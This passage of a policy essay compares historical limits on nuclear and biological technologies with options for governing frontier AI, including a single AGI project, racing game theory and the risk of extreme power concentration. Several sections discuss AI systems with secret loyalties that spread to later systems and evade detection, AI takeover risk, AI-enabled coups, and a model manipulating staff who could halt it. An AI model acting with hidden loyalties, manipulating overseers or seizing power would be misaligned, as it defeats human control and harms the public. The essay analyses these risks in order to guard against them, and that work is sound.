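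Scholars still disagree about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to avoid war. But in a harsher remark of November 1948, which Time magazine quoted years later, Russell said that the West must either fight and win a war before Russia had the bomb or submit to Russian rule. Blitz's distinction is real but small, because a threat works only if the country making it is prepared to carry it out, and Stalin was unlikely to surrender control of Soviet arms.

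As a rough calculation, suppose that a preventive war would have killed 5 million people and that a later war between two nuclear powers would have killed 500 million. The preventive war would then have saved lives on average if it lowered the chance of the later war by more than one percentage point. Russell thought the later war almost inevitable, so the case for preventive war looked overwhelming. But bombing the Soviet plants would not have erased what Soviet physicists knew. If it had set them back five years, and the yearly chance of nuclear war between the two powers was 0.2 per cent, it would have removed about one percentage point of risk and, on average, saved about as many lives as it took. To save more, the United States would have had to keep attacking the Soviet Union or occupy it.

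The two powers have avoided nuclear war for more than 75 years since the monopoly ended. That counts heavily against Russell's near-certainty, though it does not show that the danger was small. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it almost certain that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail.

The United States refrained from attacking the Soviet Union mostly for practical reasons. It had few bombs and did not know where the Soviet plants were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The American public wanted the troops home. Some officials thought an unprovoked attack would violate American principles, and many believed alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war. Zaidi and Dafoe add that overconfidence may have helped keep the peace, because officials who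 expected the monopoly to last for years saw no need to hurry. Public support for preventive war did not grow much until after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

### A treaty that left five holders in place

Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964, and in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was meant to stop the number growing. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because they had tested bombs by the end of 1966. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets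 no deadline.

The restriction has been incomplete but has lasted more than half a century. Of the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Los Alamos National Laboratory counts modern nuclear safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy. These safeguards rely on inspections, which the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants considered inadequate on their own.

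It is unclear how much the treaty contributed to this restraint. Sandberg attributes the restraint more to political pressure than to law, and notes that governments could restrict materials and key components even after the general secrets were known. American protection probably mattered too. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but unlike Britain in 1947, they had a powerful ally committed to defending them. Force also played a part, though only against weaker states. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq, a member of the treaty, later pursued a bomb in secret, and inspectors learned how far it had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

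The treaty did much less to restrain the five holders. The world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. It has since fallen to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed.

### Pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting genes from animal viruses into them. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

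The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would not do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines that bound the scientists it funded. The agency relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria.

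Asilomar is the best example of a delay that ended on purpose. The organisers had already planned the conference when they called for the moratorium, and they used the time to design safeguards. But the delay was short and required little sacrifice from the participants, and since the danger turned out to be small, it does not prove that scientists can avert a large one. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted that the method would work as well again, because most of the scientists of 1975 worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now work for companies.

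A later pause went less smoothly. In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new abilities, in this case dangerous ones. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It asked other laboratories to stop voluntarily, but it controlled only its own funding and could not compel foreign or privately funded laboratories to stop.

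Officials used the pause to commission a long study of risks and benefits, but scientists still disagreed widely about the risk. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working on such flu viruses had a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a pandemic. By the formula for many holders, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of causing one. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that a pandemic from this work should happen less than once in 33 billion years. The three-year pause postponed this argument without resolving it. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and required an extra review before it funded such projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

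The newest case is the mirror bacterium, which does not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and living things consistently use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that its natural predators might be unable to eat it. It could then spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to build one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

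The call is still only a request, and no inspectors enforce it. It came at a good time, because the signatories thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, and few laboratories would have to change their plans. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limit should be. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but the machinery for producing them in quantity would also be a step towards a mirror cell. The restriction will be harder to maintain if somebody strongly wants that machinery.

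### The Soviet biological programme

Voluntary pauses worked among scientists who published their results, but a treaty did not stop a secret state programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and was one of the first to join. At about the same time, it was greatly expanding its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet scientists even attended Asilomar while their government was starting to use the new genetic methods for weapons.

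The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it throughout its membership. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the explanation plausible. The West learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

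Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. If Alibek is right, the lack of verification (checks that parties are keeping an agreement) let the Soviet Union cheat and also let its officials believe that everyone did. Inspection would have been difficult, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons. States negotiated over an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose company secrets without catching cheats.

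The violation did little damage to the countries that kept the treaty. The Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, and they gave it no decisive advantage because both sides had nuclear arsenals. A treaty can thus survive cheating when the cheater gains little. Sandberg thinks the taboo against biological weapons has helped to limit their spread despite the lack of enforcement.

### What carries over to AI

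Commercial value, visibility and the number of actors differed a good deal among these cases.

| Restriction | Who had to comply | What outsiders could check | Commercial value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly | Nobody else had agreed to it | Very little inside the Soviet Union | Uncertain |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly every state | Uranium, reactors and fuel plants | Moderate, from nuclear power |
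| Recombinant DNA moratorium | A small field of mostly public laboratories | Published work | Unproven |
| Gain-of-function pause | Scientists with US federal grants | Grant records | Small |
| Call against mirror life | A few laboratories | Published work | Small so far |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Member states | Almost nothing | Large for the same equipment |
| Limits on frontier AI | A few companies now, perhaps many later | Chips and data centres, but not algorithms | Very large |

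AI is worth far more money than the other technologies were when people restricted them. Atomic energy had no clear economic value in the 1940s, and governments controlled and paid for all of it. Private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. A long delay would therefore cost much more than the seven-month delay before Asilomar, and it would have rich opponents. But companies can be easier to restrain than governments. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect the technology itself, because businesses avoid legal uncertainty and most scientists want to work openly. A law could therefore slow the leading AI companies quite effectively if their own governments wanted it to.

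AI development is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme but harder to hide than a biological one. The largest data centres are about as easy to find as a uranium plant, so a limit on compute could use some of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's methods. An improved algorithm is more like a technique in biology, which anyone can use in secret. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, inspectors would see less of what matters each year. They also cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might honestly disagree about which was ahead.

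AI has few leading developers, which is encouraging, but having few parties was not enough in 1946, when an agreement between two governments would have settled most of the matter. The order of concessions would again be a problem. A country behind in AI would want the leader to stop before it allowed inspections of its own data centres, while the leader would want to inspect them before stopping. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals to put advanced AI under one international body, on the model of the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans, face some of the obstacles those plans faced. They see one helpful difference, which is that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence, whereas Stalin was already racing for the bomb.

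They are also unsure whether the argument for preventive war will return. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to attack the other over software its leaders regard as science fiction. The danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself and its rival expected to be left defenceless. In the 1940s American leaders felt little urgency because they knew little about the Soviet programme. Good intelligence about a rival's AI might make a treaty easier to check, but without a treaty it could give a country a reason to attack.

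Zaidi and Dafoe point to two further differences that make AI harder to restrict. First, everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the risk of an AI accident is still partly theoretical. Asilomar and the call against mirror life suggest that specialists can act on a theoretical danger, but they had to give up little to do so. Second, a country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back gains little from having more, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A secret AI programme could therefore gain far more than Biopreparat did, and a treaty might collapse if it tolerated one such programme.

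## What a single AI project would gain and lose

A government that doubts its rivals would keep a treaty on AI might prefer a monopoly, because it can start building one at home without anyone else's consent. The usual proposal is a single project that replaces competing developers, which the government could create by merging the companies or closing all but the leader. In the United States, it might not have to nationalise anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act gives the President power over supplies that national defence requires. Read literally, the Act might let a government project take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though this might not work without support from Congress or the courts.

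At its best, a single project would remove much of the pressure to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one level of danger at which work stops, and no domestic competitor would gain from the pause. It could also pool chips that now belong to several companies and pull further ahead of foreign rivals. It would have fewer systems to guard, and anyone who wanted to halt the work would have fewer people to convince.

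Much of this value lies in the project's lead, which it can use to take more time. The extra time would be most useful after AI matches people but before it far surpasses them, because researchers would then have dangerous systems to study and might still be able to correct their mistakes.

### Spending a lead

Suppose the project's rival needs six months to reach the project's present capabilities. If the project stops and the rival keeps its speed, the rival catches up after six months. If the project continues at half speed, the rival catches up after twelve months, in which the project makes the progress it would normally make in six. Either way, the project gains six months of extra time. In general, a project that slows to a fraction s of its normal speed loses its lead after 6/(1 − s) months and still gains six months. Researchers get all of that extra time with one generation of systems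 if the project stops, and a little with each generation if it slows slightly.

Several things could shorten the six months. If the rival responds by working 50 per cent faster, a full stop can last only four months. If thieves copy the model's weights, the lead ends almost at once, provided the rival has the chips and skill to use them. If the chance of theft were 10 per cent each month, the project would have a 53 per cent chance of keeping its weights secure for six months. On average, it would have about 4.7 months before the weights were stolen or the rival caught up.

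That monthly figure is only an illustration, but the danger is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five would withstand a top-priority attack by a well-resourced state. A rival can also close part of the gap by training its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or it can sabotage the leader's data centres.

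A larger lead would leave more room for such losses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a draft plan from a research group, suggests that a project backed by several governments could carry out training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If methods become twice as efficient every eight months, as in Carlsmith's calculation, three times the compute would put the project about 13 months ahead, and ten times would put it about 27 months ahead. But some of this lead would only offset the earlier arrival of AGI caused by the project itself. If pooled chips bring AGI six months sooner and the project then waits six months, it is back at the original date, although its researchers will have had more capable systems to study during the wait. The plan accepts earlier AGI in exchange for being able to stop and start, and considers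 this a fair trade.

### One Western project or several

Forethought had already weighed the general question in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, published in December 2024, which considers racing, power and security in turn. "Western" here mostly means American.

The benefit of ending the race at home may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can compete with each other and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A larger lead would leave the United States freer to slow down, but China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the model weights or even blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also cancel out the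 speed gained by pooling chips. A government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project*, one reader argues that a merger would slow progress massively, which would help anyone who wants more time. A co-author replies that untargeted bureaucracy would also make the safety work less competent.

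Concentrated power is a clearer drawback of a single project, according to the analysis. The project would have more resources than any company it replaced, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. For example, its builders might give its models secret loyalties, hidden biases towards the interests of a small group. With no competitor, the project could keep its best systems to itself and leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would also work more closely with the President, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

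Careful design could reduce this drawback. One proposal would restrict the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, while more than five private companies adapt the models and sell them. But such limits are only policy, and officials can drop a policy more easily than they can get rid of real competitors.

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could count on government help. It would also be a more attractive target and perhaps a bigger one. A crash programme with 1,000 staff might offer spies more openings than three companies with 100 each. One commenter, who thinks several projects would be less secure, supposes that hackers have a 50 per cent chance of success against a single project and, because they must divide their efforts, a 33 per cent chance against each of three. The chance of at least one theft from the three is then 70 per cent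 (1 − 0.67³). For three projects to be as safe as one, each would have to keep its risk below about 21 per cent. State protection might achieve this, and one author expected the US government to be able to secure between two and five projects to a high standard.

The analysis finds the overall effect very unclear, but guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The guess could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, if regulation fails to restrain American companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. It could also be wrong if somebody finds a reliable way to stop a project's leaders from abusing their power, though the analysis had not found a convincing one. It treats the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement as more important than the number of projects.

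The paper also argues that a merger is not inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, there is room for a second developer. Governments can get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the developers.

Another reader objected that the argument depends entirely on a low probability of AI takeover. If AI systems are likely to seize power, the quality of whichever project develops them first matters more than who was meant to be in charge. The authors did put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent. One of them replied that even a much higher estimate would not settle the matter, because a merger might intensify the race with China and so make takeover more likely, and added that a human dictatorship is not obviously better than an AI one.

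Suppose that a merger raises the chance of lasting dictatorship by five percentage points, and that dictatorship and takeover are equally bad. If the merger also cuts the risk of takeover by a quarter, it takes two points off an 8 per cent risk, which is too little to justify it, but ten points off a 40 per cent risk, which is enough. If it instead raises the risk of takeover by a quarter, a higher starting risk makes the merger look even worse. So the reader is right that the level of risk can change whether a merger is justified, but only if the merger would make takeover less likely, and the authors doubt that it would do so by much.

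A third reader compares each new AGI to a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a misaligned system, the chance of at least one such system would be 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. The authors reply that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and that one responsible developer could find a solution and share it, or at least prove that safe development is commercially possible. One of them thinks this benefit outweighs the added risk for now, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI can design world-ending weapons. An author who had since become more worried about racing wrote that two projects are probably better than one, and also better than six.

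### Who would hold the monopoly

The simplest holder of a monopoly is one government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The danger of abuse would then come from the President and the project's leaders instead of company executives. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* observes that a government's power to take over a company does not restrain the government's own project. Other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or by withholding chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model.

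In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". The coalition would keep chips from its adversaries and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even the adversaries were better off giving up the competition. An entente need not be a single project. The coalition could have a monopoly while several companies inside it continued to race each other.

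Anthropic supports strict export controls on chips to keep democracies ahead, arguing that governments which answer to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. Those checks do less to protect people outside the coalition, who cannot vote in its elections, and they could also weaken within the coalition. Amodei wrote in January 2026, as The Decoder reports, that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole strategy is flawed and runs against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences.

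An international laboratory would put the work under joint control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases its proposal on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites, because AGI will probably also have mainly commercial uses. The 2026 plan turns this into a treaty with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive cheap access and a share of the equity, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

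The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what aims to give the models or whether to release their weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block such a decision. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would keep one part of the encrypted weights, and it would take six of the nine founders to unlock them.

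The switches and the encryption matter more than the votes, because a government determined to seize the project could ignore a vote. But a model's weights normally have to be readable while it runs, and half of the computing power would be on American soil. The plan calls for splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

A laboratory under the United Nations, as in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would give authoritarian governments a say and could stall in the Security Council. One author of the 2024 analysis thinks the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging only American ones, because Washington can regulate a race between its own companies but not a race with China. Another thinks the two countries are very unlikely to agree to cooperate.

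| Holder | Who could most easily abuse the monopoly | Who could restrain them |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Its executives | Its government |
| One government | Its leader and the heads of the project | Courts and legislators at home, and rival states |
| Coalition of democracies | The strongest member, or all members against outsiders | The other members, if they control chips or weights |
| United Nations laboratory | Officials, or a state that seized the plants it hosted | Other states, if they could agree to act |

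Widening the project's membership makes it harder for one leader to take over, but it also leaves fewer countries outside that might resist it. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that a consortium including the whole chip supply chain would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, so threats against it would be less likely to work.

### Keeping the option to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a single AI project safer if the United States creates one, and takes no position on whether it should. The proposal has seven parts: fast reporting of dangers, rules for pausing, a board with binding powers, independent audits, a group to track rivals and prepare for diplomacy, work on verification methods, and limits on using AI to speed up the research. Together, these measures should let the project's leaders abandon the sprint to AGI if they find they cannot finish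 it safely.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line by pulling a cord. The request would go to one official who has no contact with the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. The staff would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

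The project would also pause at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a new model and before staff use it in their own research. At each checkpoint, the developers would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. American nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

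Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced AI before developers can build it, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A project that is six months ahead can't pause for three years to work on a safety case unless its rivals wait too, so its diplomats and verification researchers may be its most important people. The strength of the project's board also depends on the law. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority, but the 2024 analysis raises the question of what would concretely stop a project from ignoring the board's checks once the project had enormous power.

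### Whether it pays to race for dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race to AGI is against the interest of everyone who joins it, including the likely winner. The case for racing assumes that developers can build AGI soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival with this advantage would be a grave threat, and that some rival is racing or will. They accept all four assumptions for much of their argument.

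If racing doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous behaviour lose much of their value when competition keeps a developer from stopping after a bad result. Even perfectly aligned AI could help a dictator, or find a rival's nuclear submarines and tempt the AI's owner to strike first. Laws and treaties against such dangers take time to negotiate, however capable AI becomes.

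A single project may also fail to gain dominance if its lead is small. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could become large, but the risk that no human controlled the leading system would also grow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the dispute as a game between two nations. In the version that favours racing, each nation gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing therefore gives a nation a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then allow for the dangers, the doubts about the prize and the benefits of cooperation, and arrive at the following payoffs for each nation.

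| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

It is now better to do whatever the rival does. If the rival races with probability q, holding back is worth 5(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q. Holding back is therefore better when q is below two-thirds. The paper warns against relying on the exact numbers, but any payoffs ranked in the same order produce such a threshold.

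The conclusion depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation. Before adding them, the paper assigns a payoff of 3 to both mutual restraint and racing alone. With those numbers, holding back equals racing only if the rival is certain to hold back, and otherwise does worse. So if the rival's decision is fixed, the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize are not enough on their own to make restraint the better choice.

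Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a rival's chance of racing is not fixed, because it rises if the other nation races. Even with the less favourable payoffs, holding back is then the better choice if it lowers that chance by more than a third, for example from 90 per cent to below 60. It is uncertain whether restraint would affect China that much. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support, in public rhetoric or investment evidence, for the view that China was racing to AGI. This finding is encouraging about governments, but AI companies are already racing.

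They take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race. The answer depends on whether a race would be worse than losing to the rival, which they acknowledge is possible because a race could end in human extinction. If a race would be worse, the 1 in the table falls below 0, and holding back is best whatever the rival does. Someone who fears the rival's rule more than a failed race will still want to join the race.

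Announcing a single project as a way to beat China would therefore make China more likely to race, and the project could use up its lead competing, though that lead was meant for safety. If the government offered from the start to stop whenever China did, and each side could check that the other had stopped, China would have less reason to race.

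## How likely a sole holder is to seize lasting power

Whoever runs the only advanced AI project might use it to take power permanently. In the past, a leader who wanted to do this needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and any of these people could refuse. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

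The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million (Hadshar 2025, *Extreme power concentration*). The leaders of such large organisations have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with enough AI workers would not. Ordinary citizens could also lose influence, because governments would no longer have a financial reason to keep workers healthy and content if AI companies paid most of the taxes.

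### How AI could make a coup easier

In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize a government. The AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) distinguishes military coups, in which part of the armed forces takes over, from executive coups, in which a leader who legally came to power removes the checks on the office.

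AI could help with both by replacing staff and soldiers. If an army trains its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, the head of state can use them to carry out orders that human soldiers would refuse. These systems might not have to outnumber the rest of the army. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

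AI systems could also be secretly loyal to whoever shaped their training while appearing to behave normally. If such a system helped build later ones, the loyalty could spread to systems that the government and the army use. Outsiders with much weaker AI would find this loyalty hard to detect.

A few people might also have exclusive access to the best systems. Companies already use some models they have not released. If AI begins to automate AI research, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large advantage in planning, persuasion and hacking, which the people with access could use against everyone else.

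By definition, a monopoly gives its holder exclusive access. It also makes hidden loyalties in the holder's system harder to find, because no other developer has a system good enough to examine it.

### Whether rulers would still need people

Some political scientists doubt that AI will free rulers from depending on their subordinates. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable officials, who might overthrow them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes how AI seems to let them avoid this choice. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

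But a ruler needs engineers to build and maintain these systems, and can't judge their work. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who came to decide who would be emperor of Rome. They could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler noticing. When computer specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government tried to keep them by offering subsidised mortgages and exempting them from conscription. Most autocracies will also have to rent their best AI from abroad, and the foreign supplier or its government could switch it off.

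Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that surveillance still leaves arrests to people, who can shirk or defect. Surveillance also makes mistakes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains that a regime must decide how suspicious somebody has to look before it acts. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 100 million people are plotting against the government. A system that catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would accuse about a million innocent people, which might provoke the revolt it was meant to prevent. A higher threshold might reduce that number to 10,000 but miss most of the plotters.

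These objections are strong when applied to the AI that governments use now, but more capable AI would weaken them. Robots could make arrests, and AI could do the engineers' work. Gunitsky limits the claim about engineers to "the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent AI researcher who expected the systems to run themselves soon. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which would make AI engineers largely unnecessary. Even if the engineers stayed indispensable, they would be a poor substitute for the old check, because a ruler who depends on 20 engineers can lose power to them while everyone else still has no say.

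### An estimate of 23 per cent

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates that there is about a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment in time. A group has control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. A group that set the goals of the AI systems that run the world and then stepped back would still count. The estimate excludes futures in which power gradually becomes concentrated among a few people without anyone deliberately seizing it.

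The figure is one author's judgement. Torges used both gut estimates and a simple model, but the model's inputs were gut estimates too.

Torges divides the danger into several routes. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, perhaps by stealing model weights, sabotaging competitors or investing on a huge scale. In the other, the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company seize power together. The leaders of the most powerful states might also agree to share control among themselves, or the head of a company might seize power without any government's help.

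Torges gets the total by adding the midpoints of the ranges for each route. For example, the route in which an autocracy overtakes the democracies has a range of 2 to 10 per cent, so it contributes 6 points. Adding is reasonable because each number is the chance that a small group ends up controlling the future by that route, and this can hardly happen by two routes at once. But the midpoint of a wide range may be too high. A midpoint based on ratios would be about 4.5 per cent for this route, because 4.5 is about as many times larger than 2 as 10 is larger than 4.5. Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower, or about 25 per cent if it included less likely routes.

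Routes that involve heads of government account for about 15 of the 23 points. An autocrat already faces few checks, has firm control of the army and could take over the country's AI developers fairly easily. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 points, because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

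That last argument holds only if the government notices in time. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects countries to depend increasingly on AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so a government that distrusts one can turn to another. If one company pulled far ahead, its government might have to rely on the company's own systems to monitor it. Torges's 8 points therefore seem too low if one private company holds a monopoly.

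*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* is far more pessimistic. It argues that whoever controls superintelligence can defeat any opposition, so the result will be a global dictatorship even if a democracy builds the system. On this view, if a US defence agency built it and the head of the programme decided to seize power, nobody could stop the attempt. This is a good reason to fear a project that one person can command, but it is less convincing if the AI would refuse such an order or several people have to approve it.

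### What happens if the assumptions change

Torges's total also assumes a 70 per cent chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage. Almost every route depends on this chance in roughly the same way, so halving it to 35 per cent would cut the total from 23 per cent to about 12 per cent. The exception is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, who would not need an advantage over one another. If that route accounted for 3 of the 23 points, for example, only the other 20 would be halved, and the new total would be 13 per cent.

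The conditions about superintelligence and alignment matter just as much. If there is only an even chance that both will be met, the overall chance of small-group control by these routes is about 12 per cent, even with the 70 per cent assumption unchanged. If both were met and a country were certain to gain a decisive advantage, the overall chance would rise to about 32 per cent (20 divided by 0.7, plus 3).

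This higher figure is the closest to the danger from a sole holder, because it applies to a world where one country is already dominant. It is an average, so the risk should be higher for an autocracy and lower for a democracy with working courts. By the thresholds in the earlier example with many holders, a monopoly with a 32 per cent chance of abuse would be much better than the open race (61 per cent), slightly better than the simple five-year delay (36 per cent), and worse than a delay that people used well enough to halve the yearly risk (18 per cent). But those thresholds cover only ten years, and they rest on the assumptions that none of the 20 holders would seize power and that abuse is as bad as the catastrophe.

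### Whether lasting rule would be as bad as extinction

Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, lost a war or fell to a revolt or a palace coup. AI could make each of these less likely to end the regime. A ruler could set the goals of AI systems that outlive any human, and might no longer face any foreign army or disloyal guard. For this reason, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* makes entrenchment part of its definition, so an ordinary dictatorship, however cruel, does not qualify.

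Permanence is a demanding standard, however. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly chance of falling would have to be below 0.07 per cent. The rulers might quarrel, or one of them might decide to give power back. Even a small chance of recovering from such a regime is a reason to prefer it to extinction, which cannot be reversed.

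The rulers' values matter at least as much. The wealth from AI would let even selfish rulers be generous at little cost to themselves, and a few might share power again once they felt safe. But ambitious people who are willing to break rules are more likely to seize power, and once they had it, they would no longer have to bargain with anyone. If they were cruel, or indifferent to some group of people or animals, the suffering could be vast and last for a very long time, whereas extinction would at least involve no further suffering.

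To compare extinction with small-group control, this section gives extinction a value of 0 and a future in which many people share power a value of 1. The table shows the risk of extinction that would be as bad as Torges's 23 per cent chance of small-group control.

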